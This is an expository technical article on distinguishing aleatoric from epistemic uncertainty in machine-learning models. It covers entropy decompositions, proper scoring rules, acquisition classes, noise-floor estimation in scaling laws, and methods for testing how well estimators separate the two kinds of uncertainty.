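# Do capable AI systems mistake irreducible randomness for gaps they can close?

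## Randomness, ignorance and calibration: the basic ideas

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty about an outcome into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains, given stated inputs, even for someone who fully knows the process that produces the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which process produces it. A forecast usually combines both in a single probability, and a reader can't tell from that number alone how much of each it includes.

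Two forecasters each hold a coin and put the chance of heads at 50%. One knows that her coin is fair. The other knows that his is biased and lands on the same side 99 times in 100, but he has no idea which side. Neither can improve on 50% for the first toss. If each then tosses once and sees heads, the first forecaster stays at 50% for the next toss, while the second moves to 98%, because he is now 99% sure that his coin favours heads.

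Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary. They also show that ordinary probability calculations lose this difference. Averaging over every possible bias of an unknown coin gives heads a probability of one half, and so does being certain that the coin is fair. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already called these "two quite different states of knowledge".

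The boundary between randomness and ignorance is less fixed than the coin examples suggest. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either one depending on the model class and the inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that whether more data removes an uncertainty depends on which data one can acquire.

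Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference may not matter to a forecaster who must act at once. It matters when the forecaster can wait, decline to answer or find out more. Suppose a correct call pays $100 and each forecaster can buy a trial toss of their coin first. Without a trial toss, both expect to win $50. Seeing one toss of the biased coin raises the expected winnings to about $98, so that toss is worth up to about $48, while a trial toss of the fair coin is worth nothing.

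### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty starts from entropy, the average surprise of a probability distribution, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The surprise at an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for an even chance and about 6.6 bits for a 1% chance. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin known to land heads 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits, because the large surprise is rare.

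Suppose a predictor has several candidate accounts of the process, with a weight on each. Write y for the outcome and h for the process. Then:

total entropy = expected entropy given the process + mutual information between process and outcome

H(y) = E[H(y | h)] + I(y; h)

The expected entropy given the process is the average surprise that remains after learning which candidate is right, and researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, which they read as epistemic uncertainty, is how much that knowledge would reduce the average surprise. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also measures how much the predictor would learn about the process, on average, from one outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with using the identity to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

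In practice the candidates are often the members of an ensemble: several models, or several runs of one model, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. To get the total, average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the result. To get the aleatoric part, take the entropy of each member's own prediction and average those. The epistemic part is the difference. Here is the calculation for ensembles of two models, all of which arrive at the same 50% forecast:

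| Probability of heads under the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both models give 0.5, learning which one is right would not reduce the uncertainty, so the whole bit is aleatoric. When they give 0.01 and 0.99, each prediction alone is nearly certain (0.08 bits), and the remaining 0.92 bits come from not knowing which model is right. When they give 0.3 and 0.7, learning which is right would remove only about an eighth of the uncertainty, even though the predictions seem far apart.

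*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the extremes to consulting several doctors. In one case every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and in the other each makes a confident diagnosis that contradicts the others. A patient who averaged the opinions would get the same answer in both cases, but only the contradictory diagnoses give an obvious reason to find out who is right.

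Not everyone accepts mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner who has ruled out all but two models, one giving heads a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the models, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of models that remain, it is close to its minimum. A third school measures it by the distance between the input and the training data, which this example doesn't specify. Disagreement seems the most useful of these for deciding what to do next, because it reflects how much the remaining ignorance matters to the prediction.

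Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position*, however, that an ensemble's disagreement covers only the hypotheses it contains and leaves out ignorance about missing ones. Disagreement among M models also cannot exceed log₂ M bits, so two models can never register more than one bit, however strange the input. If both models give 0.5 for a coin that actually lands heads 99 times in 100, the entire bit of predictive uncertainty is wrongly counted as aleatoric. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore treat the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as the model's estimate of what further data would resolve, and show that this estimate can be far off even in very simple settings.

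### Scoring a forecast

Checking a stated probability against what happens requires a score, and a badly chosen score rewards exaggeration. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that forecasters minimise, on average, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Brier's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For an event whose true chance is q, a forecaster who states p pays on average

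q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The squared term is zero only when p equals q. The forecast does not affect q(1 − q), the noise floor, which is the lowest average error that any predictor could reach with the stated inputs. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who states 70% has an average error of 0.21. Stating 90% raises the average to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is a penalty equal to −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecaster with correct beliefs has an average penalty equal to the entropy, so the values in bits in the table above are also that forecaster's expected losses.

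Calibration is a weaker standard. It requires only that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads for the first toss of each of a thousand biased coins, half favouring heads and half tails. That forecaster is as well calibrated as one who gives 50% for each of a thousand fair coins.

### Two opposite errors

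A system can confuse the two kinds of uncertainty in either direction, treating noise as a gap it can close or a closable gap as noise.

Treating noise as a gap that can be closed wastes effort and can make forecasts worse. If the holder of the fair coin records a thousand tosses in the hope of predicting the next one, she still faces one bit of uncertainty per toss. Anyone who searches random data for long enough will find a pattern, so she may become convinced that heads is due. If she then raises her forecast of heads from 50% to 70%, her average logarithmic penalty rises from 1 bit to 1.13 bits per toss.

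The holder of the biased coin makes the opposite mistake if he attributes his uncertainty to chance and keeps predicting 50%. His loss is one bit on every toss. A single observation would have reduced that to 0.14 bits on average, and a few more would have brought it close to the 0.08 bits that are due to noise. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the same mistake in statistical practice, where someone who labels an uncertainty aleatoric stops trying to reduce it and may miss improvements from a richer model or another source of data. Their example is a straight line fitted to curved data. The remaining errors can look like random scatter, and more points of the same kind will not remove them, but fitting a curve would.

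Neglecting a closable gap is probably the harder of these mistakes to catch. Needless searching shows up as an expense, whereas a forecaster who stays at 50% looks suitably modest and may be perfectly calibrated. Still, some closable gaps aren't worth closing. If a trial toss costs $60, the holder of the biased coin should guess rather than pay for one.

### Three places to test

Researchers can look for either error in a model's internal estimates, stated beliefs and actions. In a model that makes neither error, some internal signal, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a pattern in the network's activations, should differ between the fair coin and the biased one even though the forecast is the same. When asked, the model should state that watching more tosses would help with the biased coin but not with the fair one. Given a budget, it should buy the trial toss only for the biased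 coin.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A deployed language model, for example, is a single network, and a researcher who treats it as an ensemble of one in the entropy formula gets a mutual information of zero. All of its uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, including whatever comes from missing knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) discusses this problem alongside a result by Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), who used probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden activations as input, to separate inherently unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. The activations contained information about this distinction that the output probabilities did not show.

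Stated beliefs can also differ from internal ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to show each answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Both the models' stated confidence and the probabilities on their answer tokens were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence stated on a ten-step scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, which suggests that it partly reflects commitment. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast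 events, distinguishes two kinds of gap. A model has an information gap when the material it gathered supports a worse forecast than the full record would, and a reporting gap when its stated probability differs from the best forecast its own material supports.

Models' actions can diverge even further from their stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ if it answers, so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence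 of 51% when penalties were 10 or more, and its choices to answer or abstain matched this rule given its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When the researchers applied the threshold for it, its average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's real belief may fit its behaviour better than its stated confidence does.

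Confidence does have some influence on what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that token probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict whether a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. Kumaran's models also abstained more often on answers that were wrong. The most likely explanation for the mixed evidence is that a model can withhold the answers it is least sure of but still fail to move its cut-off when the stakes change.

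These abstention experiments all use questions that have a right answer, so they mostly measure how well a model handles gaps in its knowledge rather than noise. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests randomness more directly. Researchers gave a model a target distribution and asked for one random draw per call, then compared the collected draws with the target by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Across eight versions of the prompt, the distance was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to write out the probabilities in a single reply, the distance fell to 0.03. Naming the model's bias in the prompt did not improve its draws, and asking it to reason step by step improved them only slightly.

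## Saying what could reduce the uncertainty

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller sees none. They add, in a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, that the terms are unambiguous only when "defined within the confines of a model of analysis".

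A forecaster who has only a record of a fair coin's past tosses faces one bit of uncertainty about the next toss, however long the record. But a tossed coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so someone who knew its full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how an aleatoric uncertainty can become epistemic. Only the available measurements differ between the two cases. Calling an uncertainty irreducible therefore means little without specifying what the predictor may observe, how much it may compute and what it may change, such as which inputs it records or where it samples.

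The same thing happens with ordinary datasets. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when plotted by a single feature, so no classifier can separate them there. Adding a second feature separates them and removes the apparent noise. But a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty has become epistemic.

The labels still matter in practice because, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn, epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. The fair coin and the coin that favours an unknown side 99 to 1 get the same forecast for one toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.1% for the fair coin and 45% for the biased one. Similarly, an engineer who treated ten parts with a shared unknown weakness as ten independent risks would underestimate the chance that all of them fail.

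### Data that cannot help

Many machine-learning researchers define epistemic uncertainty more simply. Kendall and Gal (2017) wrote that it "can be explained away given enough data", and in practice "enough data" usually means more examples of the kind already collected. Robin Young's *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* uses a small example to show where this definition fails.

Young states the example in symbols, but it could be a device with two buttons and a hidden switch, which the factory set to red or green by tossing a fair coin. Button A lights a red or green lamp with equal probability, regardless of the switch. Button B always lights the colour of the switch. A forecaster has a log of only button A presses and must predict what button B will do. The log contains no information about the switch, so the forecast stays at 50% however long the log is, but a single press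 of button B would remove all the uncertainty.

By the entropy formula, button B has one bit of total uncertainty. Knowing the switch's position would remove all of it, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole bit is mutual information, which the standard measure counts as epistemic. But no amount of further training data would remove any of it, so by the standard definition it is not epistemic. If all uncertainty must be either epistemic or aleatoric, the bit must be aleatoric, which contradicts the aleatoric term of zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the standard measure and the standard definition.

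The remedy is to say which data one means. An acquisition class is the set of ways of getting more data that are open to a predictor. As before, h is the process and y the outcome. Write D for the existing data and z₁, …, zₖ for new observations. The epistemic uncertainty that a class cannot remove is the lowest value that any plan in the class can approach, with any number of observations:

irreducible epistemic uncertainty = inf E[I(h; y | D, z₁, …, zₖ)]

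Adding a plan to the class can only lower this value or leave it unchanged. In the example it is one bit if the class contains only presses of button A, and zero if it also contains a press of button B. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric, reducible by more data of the same kind, and reducible only by data from another source. Here is the division, in bits, for some simple cases:

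| Outcome to predict | Aleatoric | Removed by more of the same data | Removed only by different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin favouring an unknown side 99 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Button B, always accurate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Button B, wrong one time in ten | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

For the unreliable button in the last row, Young also calculates how fast each kind of data reduces epistemic uncertainty. Presses of button A still reveal nothing. Each press of button B multiplies an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the error rate. For an error rate of one in ten, this factor is 0.6, so ten presses leave less than 0.01 bits.

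Real datasets seldom leave out the relevant cases, but they often contain very few of them. Suppose one press in 10,000 in the log is of the unreliable button B. The uncertainty then shrinks as the log grows, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original 0.53 bits remains after 7,800 presses. In general, halving the share of relevant cases doubles the number of ordinary samples needed to reduce the uncertainty by the same amount.

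Young argues that defenders of the definition concede the point if they say it isn't meant literally and that "reducible" means reducible in principle by some data, because they must then say which data. The literal reading is also built into working systems. Some active-learning programs, which choose examples for people to label, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by drawing more samples from the same source. Researchers also validate uncertainty estimates by checking that they shrink as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this shrinkage written into its formula. The proof is only a few lines long, and it is useful mostly because it exposes this reliance on the literal reading. A single epistemic score doesn't show whether to collect more data or different data, and the usual measure, disagreement within an ensemble, can fall to zero while the real uncertainty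 remains.

### What an observation is worth

Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation z reduces epistemic uncertainty about y. On average over the existing data D, the reduction is:

I(h; z | D) − I(h; z | y, D)

The first term is the information z carries about the process. The subtracted term is the information z would still add for someone who already knew y. The total information y and z carry about the process can be added up starting with either one, and setting the two sums equal gives the formula.

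Pressing the accurate button B reveals one bit about the switch and would reveal nothing more to someone who knew what the button does, so it is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Suppose the device has a second hidden switch, which controls only a button C. Pressing C also reveals one bit about the device, but it would reveal that same bit to someone who already knew B's colour, so it is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits for predicting B. An experimenter who chose observations by how much they reveal about the process could therefore use every available press on button C.

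The value can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are tossed out of sight and a forecaster tries to predict the second, treating the first as the unknown process. Learning the first would not help, so the one bit of uncertainty about the second is entirely aleatoric. Then a sensor reports that the coins match. The forecast for the second coin is still 50%, but anyone who looked at the first would now know the second, so that bit has become epistemic. The formula gives 0 − 1 = −1 because the observation raised epistemic uncertainty by one bit.

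If a predictor starts from correct assumptions and updates properly, extra data never raises its total entropy on average, so any rise in the epistemic part must come with at least as large a fall in the aleatoric part. Young's claim that some data "strictly hurts" is about the epistemic part, not the quality of the forecast. The sensor gave the forecaster a reason to look at the first coin without making the forecast worse.

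Young measured a milder version of the effect. Two candidate processes behaved identically within the range of the data but varied by different amounts outside it. As the number of observations grew from 2 to 32, epistemic uncertainty about a point just outside the range rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits. Each candidate's forecast for that point became sharper, which made the difference between the candidates matter more.

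This leads to a one-sided test. If epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as ordinary data accumulates, ordinary data can help. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that it can't, because slow learning also looks flat. Young ran the test ten times on a problem where ordinary data could not distinguish the candidate processes and ten times on one where it could, and got the right answer every time. The test also requires a trustworthy estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is available when the candidate processes are known in advance but usually not for a trained network.

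### Are two categories enough?

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many things. "Aleatoric" can refer to the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the data used for evaluation, or the entropy that a model's predictions would still have after training on infinite data, and these quantities need not be equal. They propose asking instead how much new data would reduce the expected loss from a decision. Answering that requires a loss function, a learning method and a policy for acquiring data.

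The policy serves much the same purpose as Young's acquisition class, but the loss function is new. For example, a coin's chance of heads might be either 60% or 80%, with equal probability. Learning which it is would improve a forecaster's average logarithmic score by about 0.03 bits, but it wouldn't help someone who only has to call heads or tails, because heads is the better call either way. The learning method matters too, since a real system may update badly and become less certain after seeing more data. Bickford Smith and colleagues also advise against relying heavily on the full split into reducible and irreducible parts, because it depends on what a model would predict after infinite data. Estimating the benefit of a limited number of further observations is more practical, though it still relies on the model's predictions of those observations.

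Kirchhof and colleagues describe a difficulty specific to chatbots and other agents built on language models. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The conversation so far doesn't determine the answer, so given that text alone, the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the agent could ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. Following an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, one could call it epistemic until the agent stops asking questions and aleatoric afterwards, at least until another useful question turns up. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the labels become subjective in such exchanges. They show that these ambiguities are common by citing a 2020 study by Min and colleagues, which found them in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries. Training on more facts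 would not help, because the missing information is what the user wants.

Defenders of the distinction can accept most of this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments could reduce, and count a clarifying question as an experiment. The reducible part is the current entropy of the model's answers minus their expected entropy after the user replies. They point out that, by this standard, an earlier method for detecting ambiguous questions had its labels backwards, because it used "aleatoric" for the uncertainty it proposed to remove by asking the user. Uncertainty that none of the listed experiments can remove is "effectively aleatoric" relative to that list. Someone has to think of the possible sources of uncertainty in advance, which they acknowledge is a weakness, and any source left off the list will look like noise.

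Engineers have their own reason to keep the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic". Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together and interact. In their example, the wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their model of the randomness is itself uncertain and improves as the records grow. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the terms remain useful during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label, as long as researchers define them.

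Uncertainty can be aleatoric, or irreducible, for a particular predictor with a given set of options, though the critics are right that no uncertainty is aleatoric in itself. An agent's options change from one turn of a conversation to the next, so anyone testing it has to specify which questions it may ask, which sources it may search and when it must answer. A question the user cannot answer should not count as an option.

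### When the obstacle is computation

A predictor may have all the data it needs and still be unable to use it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. If the generator is good, no program that runs in reasonable time (polynomial in the length of the seed) can distinguish the string from coin tosses or predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on that conjecture being true.

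Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure randomness relative to a limit on computing time. They choose the program that, within this limit, gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the length of the program and the average surprise that remains under its predictions. The program's length is the "epiplexity" of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time could learn. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy. Suppose a good pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is only 256 bits, because everything follows from the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to its full length, here a million bits, and that the output contains almost no structure to learn.

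This case shows that an acquisition class alone doesn't settle what is reducible. None of the uncertainty is aleatoric, since the seed determines every bit. A predictor with unlimited computing time could try every possible seed, and would probably need only a few hundred bits of output to identify the right one. More of the same data would therefore remove its uncertainty, but no amount of output helps a realistic predictor, which would have to obtain the seed some other way.

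Finzi and colleagues also tested language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models received a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, they quickly reached the best possible predictions. Under rule 54, they kept improving as the researchers used more computing power. Under rule 30, they made no progress at all. All three rules are deterministic, so none of the prediction error is irreducible. But a researcher who judged rule 30 by its training curve alone would take it for pure noise.

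Rule 30 is easy to calculate. The 48 steps take about 3,000 look-ups in a table with eight entries, and a model that could write and run a short program would get the row exactly right. When Finzi and colleagues used only 8 steps, their model learned to predict rule 30 in the forward direction. The failure at 48 steps is therefore best read as a limit on networks that answer directly, without working through the steps. A test of whether a system can recognise randomness should specify whether it may use tools or write out intermediate steps.

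### Estimating a noise floor

The most direct way to estimate a noise floor is to repeat the same input and see how much the outcomes vary, which requires no model of the process. For yes-or-no events scored by squared error, two outcomes per input are enough. If the event has probability q, two independent outcomes differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the noise floor. At q = 70%, the pairs differ 42% of the time, so the floor is 0.21. Repetition also correctly gives a floor of zero for rule 30, where the same starting row always leads to the same final row.

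The estimate comes out too high if inputs that look identical differ in some way that nobody recorded. Suppose a large box holds biased coins, half favouring heads 99 to 1 and half favouring tails by the same odds. If the record shows only that each toss came from the box, pairs of tosses differ half the time and the estimated floor is 0.25. If the record also identifies the coin, tosses of the same coin can be paired, and the floor falls to about 0.01. The higher figure is correct only for someone who cannot tell the coins apart. Repeats can also make the floor look too low. Two readings taken a second apart from a thermometer that runs a degree too warm will agree closely, and their difference will not reveal the error they share.

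Text rarely offers repeats, because a passage of any length usually occurs only once. Researchers either use a larger model as a stand-in for the truth, which counts that model's own errors as noise, or extrapolate from the losses of models of different sizes. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the extrapolation, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which researchers call the Chinchilla law:

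L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted E as the entropy of natural text. This is sound in principle, because a model's expected logarithmic loss is exactly the entropy of the output given the input plus the model's reducible error, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains. That paper also divides this entropy, which larger models and more training data do not reduce, into a part that more context could resolve and a part that it could not.

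But researchers can only observe losses at the sizes they have trained, so their estimate of E depends on the shape they assume for the rest of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial E, while an alternative called Farseer gave one close to zero. The paper favours the lower value, partly because a long enough stretch of code usually occurs only once in a dataset and so has only one observed continuation. This is weak evidence, since a random coin toss also has only one observed result if the coin is tossed once. It is still plausible that longer contexts make code much more predictable.

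Leaving out the constant, E, doesn't solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves to six models from the Pythia series with and without it. Omitting it made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times as large and changed the estimated exponent, which describes how fast the loss falls with size, by a factor of almost two. Subtracting E from the losses before fitting a simpler curve requires a very accurate value of E, which usually has to come from a fit that includes it.

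Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares models that process images with and without a separate visual component. The researchers gave both designs the same floor and described this as an assumption, since separate floors could absorb differences between the designs without reflecting a true limit. When they cut the floors to 5% of their fitted values, every exponent fell. But for the design with the visual component, the exponent relating loss to computing power was still about twice as large for combined images and text as for text alone (0.144 against 0.073).

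A fitted constant can also appear where there is no noise. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that compress a language model's internal activations and then reconstruct them. A large enough network could do this perfectly, so the researchers expected the error to approach zero as networks grew, but their curves fitted substantially worse without a positive constant. They suspect that some of the activations have little structure and are very slow to learn. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04 on random numbers, compared with about 0.26 on real activations of a similar size. At those rates, making the network ten times larger would cut the error by about 9% on random numbers and 45% on activations. Over the range of sizes that researchers can train, an error that falls so slowly is easy to mistake for one that has stopped falling.

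A sensible precaution is to work with a range of values for the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text with a 512-byte context. The best loss achieved under the same settings was 0.638, by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, and the researchers check their results with both values. The achieved loss is a firm upper limit on the floor if the model did not see the test text during training. If the extrapolated value is right, a perfect model could remove only about 7% of Kimi's loss. But no comparable measurement sets a lower limit on the floor, so the true room for improvement could be much larger.

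## Splitting a model's uncertainty into two parts and checking the split

A noise floor describes a whole dataset, but a system deciding whether to look further into one case needs separate estimates of the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in that case. It can rarely get them by repeating the input, so researchers have built estimators that compute them from a trained model. Each estimator depends on an assumption that may not hold.

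### How the estimators work

The simplest way to get an aleatoric number is to have a network predict the size of its own errors. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, did this for tasks such as estimating the distance to every point in a photograph. For each point the network outputs a prediction f and a noise variance σ². If y is the true distance, training minimises the average of

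(y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger variance shrinks the first term but raises the second, so a large variance everywhere makes the sum large. For a given error, the sum is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. If predictions for distant objects are typically off by 2 metres, the variance there should settle near 4, without anyone labelling the uncertainty by hand.

This method treats the remaining error as noise, so the noise estimate includes any error from a poor fit, such as a straight line fitted to curved data. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) describes a related result by Seitzer and colleagues, who showed that such networks can lower their loss by inflating the variance instead of improving the prediction.

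A network with one fixed set of weights gives no epistemic number. Bayesian methods supply one by considering many sets of weights that could explain the data. An exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Kendall and Gal ran the same network several times on each input, switching off a random selection of its units each time, a method known as dropout sampling. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights. In both cases the predictive variance splits as follows:

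total variance ≈ variance of the predictions + average of the noise variances

Suppose three runs predict a wall at 10, 12 and 14 metres, with noise variances of 1, 1 and 4. The epistemic part is the variance of the three predictions, 2.7, and the aleatoric part is the average noise variance, 2, so the total is 4.7. For classification, researchers usually apply the entropy formula to the runs' probabilities instead. Either way, they assume that the runs differ as much as the plausible explanations of the data do.

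An evidential network is designed to estimate both parts of the uncertainty in a single run. Its output works like a record of imaginary observations. For a coin, a record of 1 head and 1 tail gives the same 50% forecast as a record of 50 heads and 50 tails, but the short record leaves almost any bias possible, while the long one implies a nearly fair coin. The epistemic number is the width of the range of plausible biases. The assumption is that training on real outcomes teaches the network how long the imaginary record should be.

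Distance-based scores are computed without using the model's predictions. The Mahalanobis method locates the training examples of each class in the network's internal features, then measures how far a new input lies from these clusters. This distance serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty has to be measured separately, usually by the entropy of the network's ordinary output. A large distance doesn't always mean high epistemic uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues point out that someone who knows a relationship is linear may be able to extrapolate confidently well beyond the data.

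### Changing one part at a time

Nobody can observe the true size of either part of a model's uncertainty about a photograph, but researchers can alter one part and see which estimate changes. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* why they must watch both estimates. If an estimator reported total uncertainty for both parts, both estimates would rise with added noise and fall with added data. The estimator would therefore pass any test that checked each estimate only against the change meant to affect it.

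Researchers add noise by replacing a known share of the training labels with random ones. The pictures stay the same, so only the aleatoric estimate should rise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) does this at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 on two ten-class datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). If the random labels come from all ten classes, the correct label keeps a probability of 91% at the lowest rate and 55% at the highest. A perfect aleatoric estimate for an unambiguous picture would then rise from 0.7 bits at the lowest rate to 2.4 bits at the highest.

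Toure and Stephens summarise the result as a ratio:

disentanglement ratio = percentage rise in the epistemic estimate / percentage rise in the aleatoric estimate

Both rises are relative to training with the original labels. A ratio of 0 means that no noise leaks into the epistemic estimate, and a ratio of 1 means that the two estimates rise in proportion. Toure and Stephens treat anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. Here are the sizes of the ratios when mutual information is the epistemic estimate:

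| Share of labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, whole network Bayesian | CIFAR-10, whole network Bayesian | CIFAR-10, frozen pretrained network with Bayesian last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.830 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.737 |

The epistemic estimate hardly changed with a Bayesian treatment of the whole network. With the frozen network at the lowest noise rate, the epistemic estimate rose almost twice as much as the aleatoric estimate in percentage terms.

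The check is only approximate, because a noisy label carries less information than a clean one, so true epistemic uncertainty should rise a little when labels get worse. The entropy formula can also hide a rise. With ten classes, total uncertainty cannot exceed 3.3 bits, so an aleatoric estimate of 2.4 bits leaves at most 0.9 bits for the epistemic estimate, however high the true epistemic uncertainty is. When de Jong and colleagues randomised every label, their epistemic estimate fell.

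Retraining on more data of the same kind should instead lower only the epistemic estimate. De Jong and colleagues trained networks on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. As the training set grew, the epistemic estimate from the entropy formula fell as it should, but the aleatoric estimate usually rose. This is probably because a network trained on a few hundred pictures fits them all and becomes overconfident, so each of its predictions has little entropy. A noise estimate from a small dataset may therefore be much too low.

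The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error combines the two checks into one score, which is 0 for a perfect split. It averages four shortfalls from the ideal, in which each estimate has a correlation of 1 with changes in its own cause and 0 with changes in the other, using the loss of accuracy as a stand-in for the cause. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, scored 0.25. Almost all of that error arose because the aleatoric estimate moved with the size of the dataset, with a correlation of 0.947 in absolute value. The epistemic estimate followed dataset size closely and had a correlation of only 0.015 with label noise. In this case the epistemic estimate deserves more trust than the aleatoric one, although a correlation doesn't show how far two quantities move together.

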